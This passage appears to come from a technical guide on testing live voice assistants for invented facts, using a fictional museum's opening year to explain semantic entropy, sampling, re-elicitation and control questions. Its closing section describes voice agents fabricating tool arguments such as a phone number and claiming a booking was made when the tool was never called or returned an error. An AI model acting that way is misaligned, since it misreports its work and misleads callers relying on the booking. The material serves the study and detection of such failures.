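The year can also change after the model recalls 1974 but before the caller hears it. In Lin and colleagues' cascade, GPT-5 found the answer and a second model, Llama 3.3, reworded it for speech. The cascade made unsupported factual claims and contradicted itself more often than the average system in the test. The rewording step probably explains part of its low score on SimpleQA. GPT-Live-1 also paraphrases what its backend returns, but nobody has published a measurement of how often it changes a fact.

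Pronunciation is another source of error. *EVA-Bench* (2026) checked whether voice agents said what they were supposed to say, and found that most of the flagged turns involved mispronounced names, codes or numbers. Some agents dropped a digit, added a character or replaced a letter with one that sounds similar.

*TELEVAL* (2025) measures such mismatches by transcribing the audio with a separate program and comparing the transcript with the model's own text. The score is 1 minus the word error rate. If the text is "It opened in nineteen seventy-four" and the voice says "seventy-nine", one word in five is wrong and the score is 80%. In a 50-word answer, the same mistake would give a score of 98%, so a high score doesn't guarantee the year is right.

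Developers have reported much stranger mismatches in OpenAI's live models, though these are individual accounts, not controlled tests. In *Bug Report*, a developer describes a shopping assistant that ran on gpt-realtime-2 in June 2026. A customer in Germany asked about protection plans for a device. The assistant correctly listed six plans, then offered to cancel a subscription and gave its expiry date as "7/21". Nobody had mentioned a subscription or that date. The logged transcript stopped at the word "I", just before the invented part, and the service gave no error message. The developer noticed the problem two or three times in about two weeks of testing.

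An older forum thread, *Creepy bug of Realtime API + Function Calling*, contains similar complaints about earlier models. In one case, the audio contained more than twice as much speech as the transcript. In another, the voice switched from Russian to Japanese. The first developer suspected the model was mixing up its tool calls with its speech, but others had the same problem without using tools. One user had not seen the problem since moving to a version from June 2025, although the report about gpt-realtime-2 came a year later.

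These failures probably explain few wrong opening years. They seem to be rare, and most sound bizarre, unlike a calm "It opened in 1972." But because they happen, a developer who checks only the logged transcripts could miss an invented date that the caller heard.

Saving the audio and transcribing it separately would catch many of these cases but would also raise false alarms. When Lin and colleagues compared transcripts of the systems' speech with reference texts, the word error rate was 7.9% for Gemini 2.5 Flash's audio model and 9.6% for GPT-realtime. Some of those errors may have come from the transcription program. If a transcript has 1979 where the model's text has 1974, someone has to listen to the recording to check which year was spoken.

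## What repeating a question in fresh sessions can show

When an answer changes between calls, asking the same question in many more calls measures how much the answers vary, but it doesn't explain why.

Suppose callers ask two assistants what year the Tilbrook Museum opened. One never learned the year and guesses from what it has learned about small museums. The other has stored 1974 but rarely retrieves it in response to the caller's question. By coincidence, both say 1972 on 40% of calls, 1968 on 30%, 1979 on 20% and 1974 on 10%. A tester could call each assistant a thousand times and still not know which had stored the year, because the two sets of answers would look alike.

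If the voice model sometimes delegates the question to a backend model, the answers can vary between sessions even when neither model is uncertain, because some callers may hear the voice model's year and others the backend's.

### How to run the test

For a test of the opening year, the tester needs the correct answer from a reliable source, such as the museum's own records, and then follows five steps:

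1. Fix the instructions, voice, tools, reasoning setting and, where the company offers one, a dated model version. Turn off any memory of earlier conversations.
2. Record the question once and play the same recording in every session.
3. Open a fresh session for each attempt, ask only that question, and save the audio along with any transcript, tool result or record of delegation.
4. Group the answers by meaning.
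5. Count the sessions in each group, and note which group is right.

If all the sessions run within a few hours, the company is less likely to change the model partway through. A second batch a week later can show whether the pattern has changed.

Grouping the answers takes some judgment. In December 2026, "nineteen seventy-four" and "52 years ago" give the same opening year. "The early seventies" could mean 1972 or 1974, and "I'm not sure" needs its own group because it isn't an invented detail. The tester should settle these rules before listening to the answers, so the results don't influence the grouping.

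Software can also do the grouping. In *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) used GPT-3.5, a text model, to group two answers together if each implied the other in the context of the question. This test could be too strict. Asked when the broadcaster BSkyB launched its digital service, a model sometimes answered 1 October 1998 and sometimes just 1998. The software put these answers in different groups, so the model looked uncertain although its answers agreed. A tester who only cares about the year can avoid this by ignoring the day and month.

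### Measuring the spread

Semantic entropy expresses the spread of meanings as a single number. If pᵢ is the share of sessions whose answers fall in group i, then

semantic entropy = −Σᵢ pᵢ ln pᵢ

where ln is the natural logarithm and the unit is the nat. Suppose ten sessions give 1972 four times, 1968 three times, 1979 twice and 1974 once. The entropy is

−(0.4 ln 0.4 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 1.28 nats

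If nine sessions give one year and the tenth gives another, it is much lower:

−(0.9 ln 0.9 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.33 nats

The entropy is zero when all ten answers agree and 2.30 nats when all ten differ. Raising e (about 2.718) to the power of the entropy gives a number that is easier to interpret. For 1.28 nats, the result is 3.6, so the answers are about as spread out as if they were drawn from 3.6 equally likely years. For 0.33 nats, the result is 1.4.

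The entropy doesn't depend on which answer is right. Nine answers of 1974 and one of 1972 give 0.33 nats whether the right year is 1974 or 1972. The tester therefore also has to report the number of right answers.

This version, which Farquhar and colleagues call discrete semantic entropy, uses only the answers. Their main version also uses the probabilities the model gave to the sentences it produced. The two performed about equally well, so the discrete version should work nearly as well for a tester who can only hear the replies.

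Entropy values from different services are hard to compare because they depend on the sampling temperature. If each year were a single choice, halving the temperature from 1 to 0.5 would cut the entropy in the first example from 1.28 to 1.08 nats without adding any knowledge. *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues, 2026) found that text models' apparent confidence matched their accuracy poorly at the fixed temperatures researchers usually choose. Tuning the temperature on a separate set of questions improved the match, but testers can't do this with most current live services.

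Variation between sessions is harmless when a question has many right answers. An assistant that names a different local museum each time a caller asks for a suggestion may be right every time. Asking what year a particular museum opened is a better test because only one answer is correct.

### How many sessions to run

If an assistant gives the right year with probability p in each session, and the sessions are independent, the chance that the right year never comes up in n sessions is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 10%, that chance is 35% in ten sessions (0.9¹⁰) and 4% in thirty (0.9³⁰).

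| Chance of the right year on each call | Never heard in 3 sessions | In 10 | In 30 | In 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 22% | 0.6% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 15% | 61% | 20% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 73% | 35% | 4% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 94% | 82% | 55% | 13% |

Ten wrong answers in a row are weak evidence that the assistant can't produce the right one. If the right answer comes up in 10% of sessions, a tester needs 29 sessions to have a 95% chance of hearing it at least once. If it comes up in 2%, the tester needs 149.

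The same arithmetic applies to good results. An assistant that is wrong on one call in ten will still make no errors in ten sessions 35% of the time. After ten right answers out of ten, the tester can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about 26%. After thirty out of thirty, that limit falls to about 10%.

Small samples also give only a rough idea of how common each answer is. If four of ten sessions give 1972, the 95% confidence interval for that answer's true share runs from about 17% to 69%. If 40 of 100 sessions do, it runs from about 31% to 50%.

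Entropy estimated from a small sample tends to be too low, mainly because the sample misses some of the rarer answers. The two assistants at the start of this section have a true entropy of 1.28 nats, but estimates from ten sessions would average about 1.11. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found the same bias in five open text models by comparing small samples with samples of 100. It also notes that ten samples can easily miss a whole group of answers. For example, if an assistant has five possible answers, and the second most common appears half as often as the most common, the third a third as often, and so on, ten sessions will miss one of the five on average.

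McCabe and colleagues correct for this with a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species a survey has missed. It counts the answers that came up exactly once, much like the singleton rate for training data. In the sample of four, three, two and one, only 1974 came up once, so the estimated chance that an eleventh session would give a new year is one in ten. If all ten sessions gave different years, the estimate would be 100%, and the tester would have little idea how many more years there were. The full correction also uses how similar the answers are in meaning. It brought the ten-sample entropy closer to the 100-sample value for all five models on all four sets of questions.

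Running more sessions reduces these errors but still doesn't show whether the model has stored the fact. Suppose the assistant says 1974 in 10 of 100 sessions. A model guessing at random among 100 years would say it about once, but a model that had learned only that the museum opened in the 1970s would say it about ten times if it guessed among the ten years of that decade. The tester doesn't know how far the model had narrowed its guess, and so can't work out how many right answers to expect by luck.

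### How researchers developed the idea

Researchers began using repeated answers to look for invented facts in text models before live voice assistants became common. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced semantic entropy, a measure of how uncertain a text model is.

Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023), in *SelfCheckGPT*, applied a similar idea to longer texts. They had GPT-3 write a Wikipedia-style passage about each of 238 subjects, mostly people, and then 20 more about the same subject. They expected that the new passages would tend to repeat facts GPT-3 had learned and would often contradict ones it had invented. In the version that worked best, ChatGPT judged whether each new passage supported a given sentence in the original, and the researchers treated sentences with little support as suspect.

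Human readers had marked 73% of the 1,908 original sentences as at least partly inaccurate. This version scored 93.4 out of 100 for finding inaccurate sentences, compared with 73.0 for random guessing, which scores high because so many of the sentences are inaccurate. Four new passages were nearly as useful as 20, with a correlation with human ratings of whole passages of 0.76 compared with 0.78.

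The closest forerunner of the repeated phone call is *Do Language Models Know When They're Hallucinating References?* (Agrawal, Suzgun and colleagues, 2023). The researchers asked each of several text models for 1,000 titles of computer science books and articles, then searched the web for each exact title. Of GPT-4's titles, 46.8% didn't appear to exist. In three separate sessions, the researchers asked the model who had written each work and checked how much the lists of authors overlapped. They compared this to how detectives interview witnesses separately and ask open questions.

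The researchers measured the results with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). Here, it is the chance that a randomly chosen invented title gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect test would score 1. For GPT-4, asking for the authors scored 0.878, and asking ten times whether the work existed did about as well, at 0.887. Asking for the authors worked better for ChatGPT and the largest Llama 2 model.

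The test failed when a false title closely resembled a real one. GPT-4 made up a book called *Introduction to Operations Research and Decision Making* and named Hillier and Lieberman as the authors in all three sessions. They wrote a real book called *Introduction to Operations Research*, so the answers were consistent even though GPT-4 had made up the longer title.

The opposite error also occurred. A model might recognize a real title but be unable to name its authors, so its answers could vary for real works too. The results support the claim that answers tend to vary more when a work is invented. This is weaker than Agrawal and colleagues' conclusion that the models often "know" when they are inventing a reference. An invented book has no true list of authors that the model could have stored and failed to recall.

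In a 2024 *Nature* paper, Farquhar and colleagues tested semantic entropy on a larger scale. They used six text models and five sets of questions covering trivia, general knowledge, biology, real Google searches and math problems, with ten sampled answers to each question. Semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790 for detecting wrong answers, compared with 0.691 for ordinary entropy, which treats different wordings as different answers.

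They describe the errors it detects as "caused by a lack of LLM knowledge". Their main experiments, which checked whether each answer was wrong but not whether the model had stored the right one, don't establish that cause. A model that has stored a fact but fails to recall it could give answers as scattered as those of a model that never stored it. Later results from Calderon and colleagues suggest that such recall failures are common in leading text models.

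### Tests on audio models

Kuan, Huang and Lee (April 2026) describe *Walking Through Uncertainty* as the first systematic study of these measures in models that take audio input. They tested three open models on recordings of speech, music and other sounds, drawing ten answers to each question. On four general benchmarks, semantic entropy had an AUROC between 0.67 and 0.84, depending on the model and the questions. In most of these tests, the models had a limited set of possible answers, which makes grouping easier than in free conversation.

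Grace and Wang (2026), in *Broadening Uncertainty Estimation for Audio Question Answering Across Methods, Formats, and Inputs*, removed the answer choices from four sets of questions, and the average accuracy of their four open models fell from 57.6% to 36.6%. On these open-ended questions, semantic entropy had a mean AUROC of 0.697, which means a randomly chosen wrong answer would have higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one about 70% of the time. That is better than chance, but a check based on entropy would miss many errors and flag many right answers.

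These questions test what a model can work out from audio, not what it has stored. It might have to identify a sound or work out what is happening in a recording. When a caller asks for the museum's opening year, the audio contains only the question and no evidence for the answer, so the 0.697 doesn't estimate how well repeated calls would detect an invented year. Both studies also tested open models on recorded material, not commercial assistants in live calls.

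One of Grace and Wang's experiments suggests what may happen when a model has little evidence. They removed the recording from multiple-choice questions but kept the question and choices. Accuracy fell by 17.8 percentage points and the answers varied more, but that variation became less useful for finding errors. On the SAKURA benchmark, the AUROC for ten-sample entropy dropped from 0.687 to 0.545, close to the 0.5 expected from chance. This is probably because many of the right answers were now guesses too, so they varied almost as much as the wrong ones. Something similar could happen with opening years that a voice model never learned, though the experiment didn't test that.

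Grace and Wang also gave the models their own uncertainty scores and asked them to revise their answers. Accuracy fell by 10.4 to 12.3 points. So telling a voice assistant that its answers vary may not help it find the right year.

### Wrong answers that stay the same

Measures of spread can't detect an error that is the same every time. In the University of Oxford's (2024) announcement of the *Nature* paper, Farquhar warned, "If an LLM makes consistent mistakes, this new method won't catch that."

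Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) studied such mistakes in text models in *Too Consistent to Detect*. They took wrong answers the models gave with greedy decoding and sampled 15 more answers to each question. If all 16 meant the same thing, they counted the error as self-consistent. Across nine Qwen and Llama models, the larger ones made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors as the smaller ones, or slightly more. If live voice models follow the same pattern, callers to a newer assistant may hear fewer wrong years that change between sessions, but still hear the ones that stay the same.

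Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 for errors that varied, but only 0.36 to 0.54 for self-consistent errors. The low scores are partly due to the test's design, since the team had selected errors whose answers didn't vary. A score below 0.5 means the right answers tended to vary more than these wrong ones.

A consistent error might be something false the model learned. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025) gives a more surprising counterexample, in which text models gave wrong answers with high certainty about facts they had shown they knew. The researchers first reused their six-answer test to find questions a model got right every time.

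They then asked the same questions in two new settings. One was the story about two students from their earlier work, and the other began with a child asking for help with a big school project. Some answers that had been right every time were now wrong.

The team measured the model's certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between the probabilities of the two most likely first tokens, and semantic entropy. For each measure, they set the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones. Between 10% and 40% of the wrong answers still counted as certain. In the child setting, for example, about 20% of the wrong answers from one Mistral model had a first-token probability above the threshold of 0.5. For the version trained to follow instructions, about 20% had a probability of 0.9 or higher.

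These figures are shares of the errors on known facts, not of all answers, and a different threshold would change them. But the confident errors weren't just random noise. When confidence was measured by first-token probability, about 27% of the trivia questions that Llama 3.1 8B got confidently wrong in either setting were confidently wrong in both, compared with 4% for randomly chosen errors.

Simhi and colleagues also tested whether a system could avoid these errors by declining to answer when it was uncertain. Of the three methods they compared, the one that measured how much repeated answers varied missed the most errors. That method is the closest of the three to asking a voice assistant the same question in fresh sessions.

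The models were small, with 7 to 27 billion parameters, and answered in text, but the result still matters for voice agents. If a business's standard instructions make the model answer 1972 instead of the 1974 it has stored, forty fresh sessions could all give 1972. The tester would measure zero entropy and might mistake the answer for a well-learned fact.

Stable answers can be false, so a developer should check the year against the museum's records even when every call gives the same answer. Scattered answers indicate that the assistant is unreliable on this question, but not why. The developer would still need to find out whether the model lacks the year 1974, can't recall it, mishears the name or delegates the question on only some calls.

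## What a separate test of the same fact can show

To find out why the assistant gets the opening year wrong, a developer has to change something about the question. One way is re-elicitation, which means asking for the same fact again in other words or settings, without adding hints. If the correct year, 1974, starts to appear after a particular change, that change is a clue to what went wrong. Other tests change the task, for example by asking the assistant to pick the year from four options.

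### Sorting errors by rewording the question

Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, ask a text model the same question in many forms and sort the questions it first gets wrong into three groups:

- Semantic illusion: at least one rewording or change of setting produces the right answer.
- Confabulation: every version produces a wrong answer, stated without doubt.
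- Expressed uncertainty: no version produces the right answer, but at least one reply admits doubt.

Suppose the assistant answers "When did the Tilbrook Museum open?" with 1972, but answers "In what year did the Tilbrook Museum first admit visitors?" with 1974. This error is called a semantic illusion, a term from psychology. For example, many people say "two" when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark, although they know the ark was Noah's.

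The team tested Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from SimpleQA and a trivia collection. They wrote 30 paraphrases of each question and combined them with five sampling settings and three instructions to give only a short answer, for 450 versions of each question. In a second scheme, they added an instruction inviting the model to say "I don't know".

About ten paraphrases gave nearly the same labels as all 30, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.8 (kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and 1 is perfect). The table shows how the errors divided with ten paraphrases.

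| Instructions | Semantic illusion | Confabulation | Expressed uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short answers only | 62% | 36% | 2% |
| Some allow "I don't know" | 64% | 4% | 32% |

Allowing the model to say "I don't know" changed the label on most errors from confabulation to expressed uncertainty, because one doubtful reply is enough to change it. The model did not become more honest under other instructions, so a museum's voice assistant without that permission could still confidently give callers a wrong year. A developer should therefore label errors under the same instructions the assistant will use with callers.

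Kim and colleagues then ran 14 published methods for detecting or correcting errors. The correction methods that rely on a model's uncertainty fixed about 30% of the semantic illusions they detected but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that bring in outside information corrected about 20% of the confabulations. With labels from the second scheme, the uncertainty-based detectors missed half of the remaining confabulations, compared with 36% of the semantic illusions. The methods varied widely, so these averages are a poor guide to any one of them.

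### How often a lucky guess passes

The test's weakness is that one right answer is enough to pass. If each guess has a 5% chance of being right, 30 independent guesses have a 79% chance of including at least one right answer (1 − 0.95³⁰). A model that never learned the opening year would therefore often be labeled as able to reach it.

The next table compares this rule with two stricter ones. The last column uses the threshold that Calderon and colleagues set in WikiProfile, more than half of eight answers.

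| Chance that each guess is right | At least 1 of 10 | At least 1 of 30 | At least 4 of 30 | At least 5 of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 26% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 5% | 40% | 79% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 10% | 65% | 96% | 35% | under 0.1% |
| 15% | 80% | 99% | 68% | 0.3% |

Kim and colleagues mainly guarded against paraphrases that hint at the answer. For each paraphrase, they compared the log-probability of the right answer with its log-probability under the original question. The difference centered near zero for both semantic illusions and confabulations, so the paraphrases weren't giving the answer away. But this check doesn't rule out luck. If rewording a question barely changes the probability of the right answer on average, some of the successes may be further draws from the same distribution.

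Labels based on ten paraphrases agree with those based on 30, but this doesn't rule out luck either. For the median semantic illusion, Gemma answered correctly on 17% of the paraphrases and Llama on 13%, or about five and four of 30. If four of 30 paraphrases get a right answer, a random ten will include at least one of them 82% of the time. The label would therefore usually stay the same whether the four right answers came from memory or from guessing.

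Given those medians, very unlikely guesses are a poor explanation for the typical case. A model with a 5% chance of guessing correctly each time would get four or more right only 6% of the time, but a model guessing among the ten years of the 1970s would do so 35% of the time. Luck is also a stronger possibility for the half of the semantic illusions with success rates at or below the median.

All these calculations assume independent tries, but greedy decoding can repeat the same guess across many paraphrases, which makes a lucky success less likely than the table's figures. Since wording made no significant difference overall in WikiProfile, 30 paraphrases may mostly repeat the same attempt and only occasionally give the model a better cue.

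The correction results provide some evidence that the labels reflect more than luck, because the methods used only the original questions and still worked much better on semantic illusions. But a question the model guesses right fairly often would also be easier to correct. The problem is clearer with a live assistant, which meets the definition of a semantic illusion if it answers 1972 on one call and 1974 on the next, even when the wording of the question is the same.

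A high threshold, such as requiring more than half of the answers to be right, would exclude the median semantic illusion and any facts that the model has stored but rarely recalls. It is better to report how often the assistant gives the right year and compare this with how often its answers about a museum that doesn't exist match a randomly chosen year.

### Choosing from four years

A multiple-choice question tests whether the assistant can recognize the year when it can't produce it. The tester might ask, "Did the Tilbrook Museum open in 1968, 1972, 1974 or 1979?"

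Repeating this question can't rule out a fixed guess. An assistant with no information about the museum may still choose the same one of the four years every time. There is a one-in-four chance that this year is 1974, in which case it will be right in all forty sessions, and those forty answers will be no better evidence of knowledge than one.

A model may also pick an answer because of its position in the list. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this by putting the right answer in the same position, A, B, C or D, for every question in a large set. With five worked examples in the prompt, the accuracy of the small text model Qwen3-1.7B fell by 57 percentage points when the right answer moved from A to B. GPT-5.2's accuracy varied by only 2 to 8 points in English, depending on the prompt, but by 21 points in Chinese. Models that reasoned at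 length before answering showed almost no effect.

Shuffling the options controls for a bias toward one position. In WikiProfile, the right answer appeared in each position exactly twice across the eight attempts. But shuffling doesn't help if the assistant is biased toward a particular answer, such as 1974, because it can choose that year wherever it appears.

The tester therefore needs to ask about many facts. An assistant that favors 1974 can get a perfect score on Tilbrook, but not on 20 museums with different opening years. If the assistant guesses on 20 museums with four options each, it should get about five right, and it will get ten or more right only 1.4% of the time.

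The false options also have to be plausible. Zotos, van Rijn and Nissim (2026), in *Corpus Prevalence of Multiple-Choice Question Options*, found that always choosing the option most prevalent in Wikipedia, without using the question, scored up to 9.0% above random guessing. They removed questions with purely numerical options from one of their sets, so the result may not apply to years. Still, 1974 would probably be too easy to pick out from 1650, 1790 and 2150. The assistant's own wrong answers make better alternatives, along with a close year such as 1973, without which an assistant that knows only "the mid-1970s" could pass.

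### Asking the model to judge an answer

Another way to test recognition is to ask in a new session, "Did the Tilbrook Museum open in 1972?" An assistant that gave 1972 in an earlier session may now reject it.

In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) tested ChatGPT and GPT-4 on 1,500 yes-or-no questions about prime numbers, US senators and flight connections. The models usually committed to "yes" or "no" in the first token and then made up a justification. For example, GPT-4 wrongly said that 9,677 wasn't prime because it equaled 13 × 745 (which is 9,685). When the researchers asked each model about its false claims in new sessions, ChatGPT identified 67% of its errors and GPT-4 identified 87%.

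In an example close to the museum case, GPT-4 named John P. Hale as a New Hampshire senator who had attended the University of Pennsylvania. When asked separately about Hale's education, it rejected that university and named Bowdoin College instead, so the earlier error couldn't have come from a complete lack of information about Hale.

Most of the questions required calculation or searching through a list, which is different from recalling a date. The errors also came after the model had already given a wrong answer. Because every claim in the checking stage was false, a model that said "no" to everything would have scored 100% at recognizing its errors.

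The checking question belongs in a new session because one invented detail may make the next more likely. In *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) studied longer answers from open text models. In Qwen3 models of increasing size, a claim was 1.08 to 1.71 times as likely to be unsupported if the claim before it was unsupported. An assistant that first invents a founder for the museum could therefore be more likely to invent the year as well, so the tester should ask for the year alone.

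*The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) tested judgments of both true and false claims. Asked for the scores of basketball games from 2013, GPT-5.4 got about 50% right. Given a score to judge, it accepted 80% of the true ones and rejected 88% of the false ones. If one person proposed the true score and another a false one, and the two judgments were independent, GPT-5.4 would accept only the true score about 70% of the time, only the false score about 2%, both about 10% and neither about 18%.

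An assistant that says "yes" to 1974 may also say "yes" to 1972, so the tester has to ask about both years, in separate sessions. Davidson and colleagues found that more reasoning made OpenAI's models more likely to accept both true and false claims. GPT-5.4 Nano, a small model, usually declined to produce facts it didn't know but was less cautious when judging them.

Facts that change are also a problem. The researchers taught open models an invented fact and then trained them on a new answer to the same question. The models began giving the new answer but accepted both answers as correct. If the museum changed its closing day, a voice assistant might likewise accept both the old day and the new one. The opening year doesn't change, but a model could have learned one year for the museum's founding and another for its current building.

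Plausible false numbers are the hardest to catch. In *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026), five text models checked 346 false numerical claims and caught between 51% and 87% of them. The errors they missed tended to be of a believable size. A date that is off by two years is that kind of error, so an assistant's failure to reject 1972 is weak evidence that it hasn't stored 1974.

### Typing and speaking the same question

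To test whether speech is the problem, the tester asks the same model the same question in text and in speech. Everything else should stay the same, including the instructions and the form of the answer. The comparison measures the speech-text gap for the facts that matter to the business.

The typed question must reach the voice model itself. A question typed into the ordinary chat window may go to a different model, as it did with ChatGPT's old voice mode. Better typed answers might then show only that the text model knew more. The tester can type the question into the live voice service if it accepts text. Otherwise, a typed test on a related model is only a rough comparison.

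Delegation and web search have to be off in both versions. Otherwise the typed question might go to GPT-6 Astra while GPT-Live-1 answers the spoken one alone, or the assistant might read the year on the museum's website. Şenol, Bernard and Liu (2026) took similar precautions in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?*. Their software checked which model had answered, turned off search and conversation history, and rejected any response for which the provider reported hidden reasoning. Of the 21 model services they selected, 15 completed the test after these checks.

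The tester should compare the results fact by fact. Suppose that, out of 20 museums, the assistant gets nine opening years right only when the question is typed, two right only when it is spoken, and the other nine either right both times or wrong both times. If typing made no difference, the 11 museums with differing results should split about evenly, and nine or more would favor typing only 3% of the time, so this result is reasonable evidence of a problem with speech.

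To help locate the problem, the tester can ask the assistant to spell the museum's name after it gives a year. Spelling it "Millbrook" would suggest that the assistant misheard. If it spells "Tilbrook" correctly after giving the wrong year, it probably heard the name but failed to retrieve the year. The check isn't perfect, because the assistant may use the later conversation to correct the name.

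### Reading the internal states

Researchers with access to a network's internal values can also look for the fact there. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) did this in *Inside-Out* with three small open text models. They sampled 1,000 answers to each of about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors.

The team trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal values, to predict whether an answer was correct. They measured how often the probe scored right answers above wrong ones. For example, if the right answer was 1974 and the probe ranked it above 1972 and 1979 but below 1968, it would score two out of three, or 0.67. On average, the probes scored 40% higher in relative terms than the best method based on the models' output probabilities.

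For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model had not produced it once in 1,000 attempts. Labeling an answer a confabulation therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the fact. If the Tilbrook assistant behaved like this, a tester could run 1,000 calls without hearing 1974 and still be wrong to conclude that the assistant had never learned the year.

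A probe can rank the right answer first even if the model hasn't stored the fact. It may have learned which kinds of answers tend to be right and scored a plausible one higher. It can also pick the right answer by luck, especially if the model produced only a few different wrong answers. With four wrong answers, a random ranking would put the right one first 20% of the time. The probes' overall advantage was statistically significant, but this doesn't show that the model had stored every fact in the 9%.

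The results also depend on the method. Sternberg and colleagues tried both a trained probe and a direct reading of the layers on their speech model. The probe ranked the spoken word among its ten most likely words 88% of the time, compared with 62% for the direct reading. The direct reading alone would have missed many words that the network represented.

In principle, a similar reading could show whether the model misheard or failed to recall, by checking whether "Tilbrook" and then "1974" appear inside the network. But a museum can't do this with GPT-Live-1 or Gemini 3.8 Live because outsiders can't inspect them.

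### Invented museums as controls

Most of these tests need a measure of how well an assistant would do if it knew nothing, which invented museums can provide. The tester makes up 20 plausible names, checks that no such museums exist, and secretly assigns each an opening year drawn at random from the real museums' years. The assistant can match these years only by luck.

If rewording the question produces the assigned year at least once for eight of the 20 invented museums, a single appearance of 1974 for Tilbrook is weak evidence that the model knows the year. If the assigned years almost never appear, even a few appearances of 1974 are worth taking seriously.

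Şenol and colleagues also used invented things, to test whether models would admit ignorance. A quarter of their 3,000 questions asked about people, places or other things that don't exist. Others asked about events after the model's cutoff, obscure true facts, or details missing from a document supplied with the question.

Invented names can make the controls too easy if the assistant declines to answer because they are unfamiliar. Its guesses about Tilbrook would then have no fair comparison. Davidson and colleagues avoided this by including winning lottery numbers, which are real but get little lasting coverage. The tester could similarly add real museums that opened after the model's cutoff. The tester could also count how often the assistant gives nearby years for Tilbrook. If 1973 and 1975 come up as often as 1974, the model may have learned the rough period but not the year.

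### A protocol for the Tilbrook Museum

The tester starts with 20 small museums, including Tilbrook, whose records give their opening years, and adds 20 invented ones. Five famous museums serve as a check that the setup works. If the assistant gets those wrong, something is probably wrong with the test. The tester then follows these steps, using a fresh session for each question:

1. Fix the model version and turn off delegation, search and memory. Remove any opening years from the instructions.
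2. Play the same recording of the original question ten times for each museum. After each answer, ask the assistant to spell the museum's name.
3. Play ten rewordings that add no hints, once each.
4. Type the same ten rewordings to the same model.
5. Offer four years in eight sessions, with the right one in each position twice. Take the false years from the assistant's own answers where possible, and include a close one.
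6. Ask the assistant to judge the right year and three false ones, one per session.
7. Put the right year in the instructions and play the original recording three more times.

This takes 45 sessions per museum, or just over 2,000 in all, so software would need to run them. Someone should still listen to the recordings where the audio and transcript disagree.

Suppose the assistant answers 1974 to one of ten spoken rewordings of the question and two of ten typed ones. It chooses 1974 in seven of the eight multiple-choice sessions. When asked to judge the years, it accepts 1974 and rejects the three false ones. With 1974 in its instructions, it answers correctly every time.

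The multiple-choice result could still be a fixed preference for 1974, so the tester turns to the other museums. Suppose the assistant chooses the right year in most sessions for 13 of the 20 real museums, and the assigned year for four of the 20 invented ones. Its success rate by luck is therefore about 20%. If it recognizes k of the real years and guesses the rest at that rate, then

k + 0.2 × (20 − k) = 13

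which gives a k of about 11. Roughly 11 of its 13 successes would reflect something it had learned, and two would be luck. Since Tilbrook is among the 13, the assistant probably learned something about its opening year. The low scores for both typed and spoken rewordings suggest that recall is the main problem, and that speech adds little. With only ten tries of each, though, a moderate speech-text gap could go unnoticed.

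Finally, the tester can turn delegation back on with search off. If the backend then gives 1974 reliably, the developer can send such questions to it, but that result wouldn't show whether the voice model had stored the year.

The table gives the main patterns a tester might find. More than one can occur for the same museum.

| Result | Explanation it favors | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1974 appears no more often than by luck in any test | The model never learned the year | The model stored the year, but these tests didn't bring it out |
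| The assistant recognizes years far more often than in the controls, but rarely produces them | Stored but not recalled | It knows only the rough period or works the year out from other clues |
| Typed questions succeed where spoken ones fail, across many museums | Losses in the speech channel | Typed and spoken questions reach the model in different formats |
| The assistant spells another museum's name | Mishearing | It might also lack or fail to recall the Tilbrook year |
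| The same recording produces 1974 and other years, in shares that rewording and typing don't change | Random sampling among several candidates | Why the model has no firm preference for 1974 |
| The same wrong year appears in every test | A learned error or a very stable guess | Which of the two it is, and whether the model has also stored 1974 |
| The answer is still wrong with 1974 in the instructions | Mishearing, a failure to use the instructions, or an error in speaking | Whether the model had also learned the year in training |
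| The answer is right only with delegation on | The voice model lacks the year or can't recall it | Whether the backend remembered the year or, if search was on, looked it up |

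## Invented details in voice agents that use tools

A voice agent is a voice assistant that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are programs such as a search or a booking system. With each tool call it sends arguments, the values the tool needs, such as a date and a name. An assistant that only answers questions can give a caller the wrong opening year, but one that also takes bookings can reserve the wrong day or tell the caller about a reservation that doesn't exist.

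### One booking call

Suppose a caller named Marlowe phones the Tilbrook Museum to book a guided tour for four people on Saturday, 12 December. If everything works, the call has five steps:

1. The agent asks for Marlowe's name and phone number.
2. It calls a search tool with the date and the size of the group. The tool returns one tour with free places, at 2:30, for £8 a person.
3. The agent tells Marlowe the time and price, and she accepts.
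4. It calls the booking tool with all the details, and the tool returns a reference number.
5. The agent confirms the booking and reads out the reference number.

An invented detail can enter this call in four ways:

- In a tool argument: Marlowe never gives a phone number, so the agent makes one up to complete the booking.
- In a claim made before the tool returns: while the search is still running, the agent says there are places at two o'clock.
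- In a misreported result: the search returns £8, but the agent says £6.
- In a claim about an action: the agent says "You're all booked" without calling the booking tool, or after the tool has returned an error.

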